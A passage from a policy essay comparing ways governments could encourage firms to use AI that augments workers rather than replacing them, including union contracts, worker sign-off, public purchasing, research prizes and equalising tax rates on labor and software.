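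Managers at Deutsche Telekom reported better service and fewer repeat calls. The case is encouraging, but there is no similar company without a works council to compare it with. One of the two researchers who wrote it up works for a US telecommunications union, which has an interest in the conclusion.

US unions have won several kinds of terms that a subsidy office could accept as evidence:

| Contract | Main terms on AI or automation |
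|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limits on AI-generated scripts, disclosure of AI material, and writers' control over whether they use AI |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
| UPS, 2023 | No new technology that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce until 2028 |
| Las Vegas hotels and casinos, 2023 | Advance notice, training and severance pay for 40,000 workers |
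| Theatrical stage workers, 2024 | Ground rules for AI, a training committee, and no outsourcing of AI work to nonunion labor |
| Some newsrooms | No job cuts driven by AI |

The newsroom contracts come closest to a condition against replacement, but if a subsidy office relied on them, someone would still have to determine why a job was cut. That would usually be an arbitrator rather than a tax inspector. The writers' terms are easier to apply because they govern what the studio gives the writer, and a writer who receives an undisclosed AI script is in a good position to complain. They also let writers decide how to use AI, which is close to what augmentation means.

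The research that Equitable Growth cites on worker representation is mainly about performance, not whether representation leads to less replacement. AI models get better when the people who use them help develop and check them, and firms get more out of AI where trust is high and staff have autonomy and training. Older studies link negotiated protections to better sales, service and staff retention. These results suggest that involving workers need not make a firm less productive, but they do not measure how many jobs firms automate. Acemoglu and colleagues give reasons to expect effects in both directions. Conflict with a union can push managers toward automation, and workers may resist even a helpful tool if it forces them to learn new skills.

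### Who signs, and who is left out

Union contracts cover only a minority of US workers, so a rule that accepted only union signatures would exclude most firms. The government could instead hold a secret ballot of the affected staff, or let them elect a committee that managers could not choose or control. US labor law forbids employers to dominate or finance organizations that deal with them on workers' behalf, so a statute would have to set up the committee carefully. A third option is an outside body. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* proposes tripartite institutions, which bring together government, employers and workers, to encourage the joint design of AI. Such a body could review plans from firms too small for a vote to be secret in practice, though it would know less about the work than the people who do it.

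Managers could also pay workers to sign. If the insurer shared half of its $400,000 credit among 200 handlers, each would get $1,000 for approving the plan. Handlers who feared losing their jobs might sign for nothing. Because the credit depends on their approval, representatives could also refuse to sign until the firm granted something unrelated to AI, such as better parking. A secret ballot, a ban on payments linked to the vote and access to an independent expert would reduce these risks but not remove them.

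The people most likely to lose may not have a vote. Much of the early adjustment to AI has come through reduced hiring, especially of young people. The insurer could promise to keep all 200 handlers and stop recruiting for ten years, and the handlers would have good reason to agree. Deutsche Telekom's agreements contain a milder version of this problem. Under a 2010 agreement, the company was to use automation first to reduce subcontracting, which gave its own employees more security at the expense of its suppliers' workers.

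A majority of workers can also vote for a plan that harms a minority. If the plan keeps 140 handlers on higher pay and dismisses the other 60, the 140 could outvote the 60. The government could require separate approval from the people whose jobs would change most, but it would first have to identify them. Future recruits cannot vote, so a payroll condition would work better for them, such as the 10% share of hours for trainees suggested above.

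### Public purchasing, grants and prizes

Acemoglu and colleagues start with health care and education because they find it hard to target human-complementary work in the abstract. Health care made up about 18% of the US economy in 2023 and education about 6%. Government insurance programs paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools.

The federal government has used this kind of influence before. In 2009, about 10% of hospitals had electronic health records. Congress then introduced payments for hospitals that adopted them and penalties for those that didn't, and within a decade nearly all hospitals had them. This shows that public money can get hospitals to adopt a technology, but not that officials can make sure it helps the staff. The government could count the hospitals that had installed electronic records, but to check whether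 an AI system helps nurses, it would have to find out how they use it.

The government could set goals for AI tools that support teachers and nurses, and then buy tools that meet them. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest adjusting what Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programs, pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. A fee for a nurse practitioner's time gives a clinic a reason to employ one, whatever its software can do. But the nurse practitioner might only approve the software's diagnosis, and doctors might lose work to less expensive staff. The American Medical Association has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do.

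The government employs public school teachers, which gives it an advantage that it lacks with the insurer. Suppose a school district with 600 pupils in classes of 25 buys software that helps teachers mark homework. If it keeps its class size, it still needs 24 teachers, who have more time for each pupil. If it raises the class size to 30, it needs only 20. The district doesn't need a declaration or a clawback to prevent that cut, since it sets the class size itself. But a district short of money may want to replace teachers as much as any firm wants to replace its workers.

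Public buyers also need people who understand AI, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the government currently lacks that expertise. They propose a federal advisory unit to help other agencies. Policy can also change quickly. In March 2024 the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies to consult employee unions about AI, but the Trump administration has since withdrawn that guidance, as Equitable Growth notes. Some states and cities have started writing their own rules for buying AI.

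Research grants work earlier, before there is a product to buy. Studies have found that some combinations of a person and an AI system do better than either alone, while others do worse, and Acemoglu and colleagues want grants for research into why. They think US federal spending on AI research, which was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, is enough to have an influence, though they acknowledge that leading research has moved to private companies. Industry hired close to 70% of new US doctoral graduates in AI in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

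They also favor prizes over contracts that specify a product in advance, because competition reveals which ideas work. Unlike a tax credit, a prize could make augmentation measurable. For example, the organizers could give the same cases to nurses alone, the AI alone and nurses using the AI, and pay only if the nurses using the AI did best. A tool would pass if nurses got 70% of diagnoses right, the AI 80% and the two together 85%.

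This test would need regular updating. If a later version of the AI got 90% right alone and 88% with a nurse, that version would fail, although both results would be better than before. Developers could also pick cases that suit the combination or weaken the AI they enter on its own, so the organizers would have to control both. Passing a fair test would show that the tool can augment nurses, but a hospital could still buy it and employ fewer nurses.

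### Taxing labor and software alike

A government can also use tax rates, without attaching conditions, to influence whether firms choose people or software. In a 2020 paper, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the US taxes labor at 25.5% but software and equipment at only 5%. Those estimates describe the system after the 2017 tax cuts, though the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) presents them as today's rates. Acemoglu is affiliated with the center.

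The economists calculated effective rates, which combine all the taxes and deductions that affect a particular kind of spending. The labor rate includes income and payroll taxes and accounts for benefits such as employers' pension and health contributions. It rises to 33.5% if the welfare payments that people lose when they earn more are also included. The rate on software and equipment includes corporate tax and personal tax on investment income, less the deductions for interest and depreciation.

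That second rate was about 20% in 2000 and 10% in the 2010s. About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation rules. In 2017, firms became able to deduct the full cost of software and equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several years. This benefit started to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025. The 5% figure may therefore still be roughly right, but it is not a measurement of the current system.

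These rates may also overstate the gap for some AI. An insurer that pays a monthly fee for a chatbot can generally deduct it as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages, so faster depreciation gives the insurer no direct advantage. But it still pays payroll tax on a claims handler's wages and not on the chatbot fee.

To find out what the gap does to employment, the three economists built a model in which firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper after tax. They then looked for the tax rates that would make households best off while raising the same revenue. The answer was 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital, so their ideal system would tax machines more than people. It would raise employment by 4%. They also compared the cost of creating jobs in different ways:

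| Policy | Rise in employment | Lost revenue per job |
|---|---|---|
| The cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s | 1.01% | More than $162,000 |
| Cutting the labor rate to 21.09% instead | 3.56% | Less than $46,000 |
| Lower capital taxes with an automation tax of 11.42% | 2.43% | $67,000 |

These numbers are less precise than they look, because they depend on how readily firms in the model switch between people and machines, and the model predates generative AI. The general argument is more reliable. If a tax system makes software artificially cheap, some firms will automate tasks that people could do at lower cost before tax.

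Equal rates would remove this distortion, and governments could apply them using tax returns that companies already file, without judging a firm's motives. But they would not target replacement. Higher taxes on software would also make tools that help workers more expensive, such as one that helps mechanics find faults. Lower payroll taxes would benefit every employer, including those that were never going to automate.

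An automation tax would be more precise, but officials would have to identify automation, which brings back the problem of defining it. In the model, the tax would also do little to deter firms from using very cheap software. The economists put the best rate under the current system at 10.15%, so a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Suppose a handler costs the insurer $60,000 a year. Software that did the same work for $55,000 would save 8.3%, so the insurer would keep the handler. Software that did it for $5,000 would save 92%, so the insurer would automate the work despite the tax.

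Rajan proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. Governments could check a firm's token bills more easily than its motives for using AI, but the tax would be the same whether a claims handler used the tokens to learn something or software used them to decide claims on its own. Firms could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own servers or buying from foreign providers. Rajan acknowledges that payments abroad are harder to track but thinks this can be solved.

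### The options compared

The table applies the three tests to each option. Its last column combines the documented cases above with inference.

| Option | Can officials check it? | Does it track augmentation? | How could a firm game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training credit | Mostly, from invoices and attendance | Weakly, since trained workers can still lose their jobs | Relabel old courses, or train people whose jobs are safe |
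| Redeployment payment | Pay is easy to check, but a change of work is not | Partly | Give people new titles for the same work |
| Wage and apprenticeship terms | Yes, from payroll records, if there are enough inspectors | No, but they can protect pay and entry-level work | Choose a cheaper job class, or request apprentices where none are free |
| Payment in arrears for named workers | Yes, from wage records | No, but it rewards keeping people | Claim for jobs that were never at risk, and stop hiring |
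| Short-time work | Partly, since real hours are hard to observe | No, it pays for people to work less | Cut hours in safe jobs |
| Worker sign-off | The signature is easy to check, but pressure is not | Potentially well, because workers know how the tool is used | Buy consent, or make a deal at the expense of new hires |
| Public purchasing | Purchases are easy to check, but use is harder | Depends on how the buyer uses the tool | Sell an automation tool as an assistant |
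| Research grants and prizes | Yes, if there is a controlled test | In the test, but not necessarily at work | Pick favorable cases or a weak comparison |
| Equal taxes on labor and software | Yes, from tax returns | No, but they remove a reason to replace people | Shift spending into whichever category has the lower tax |
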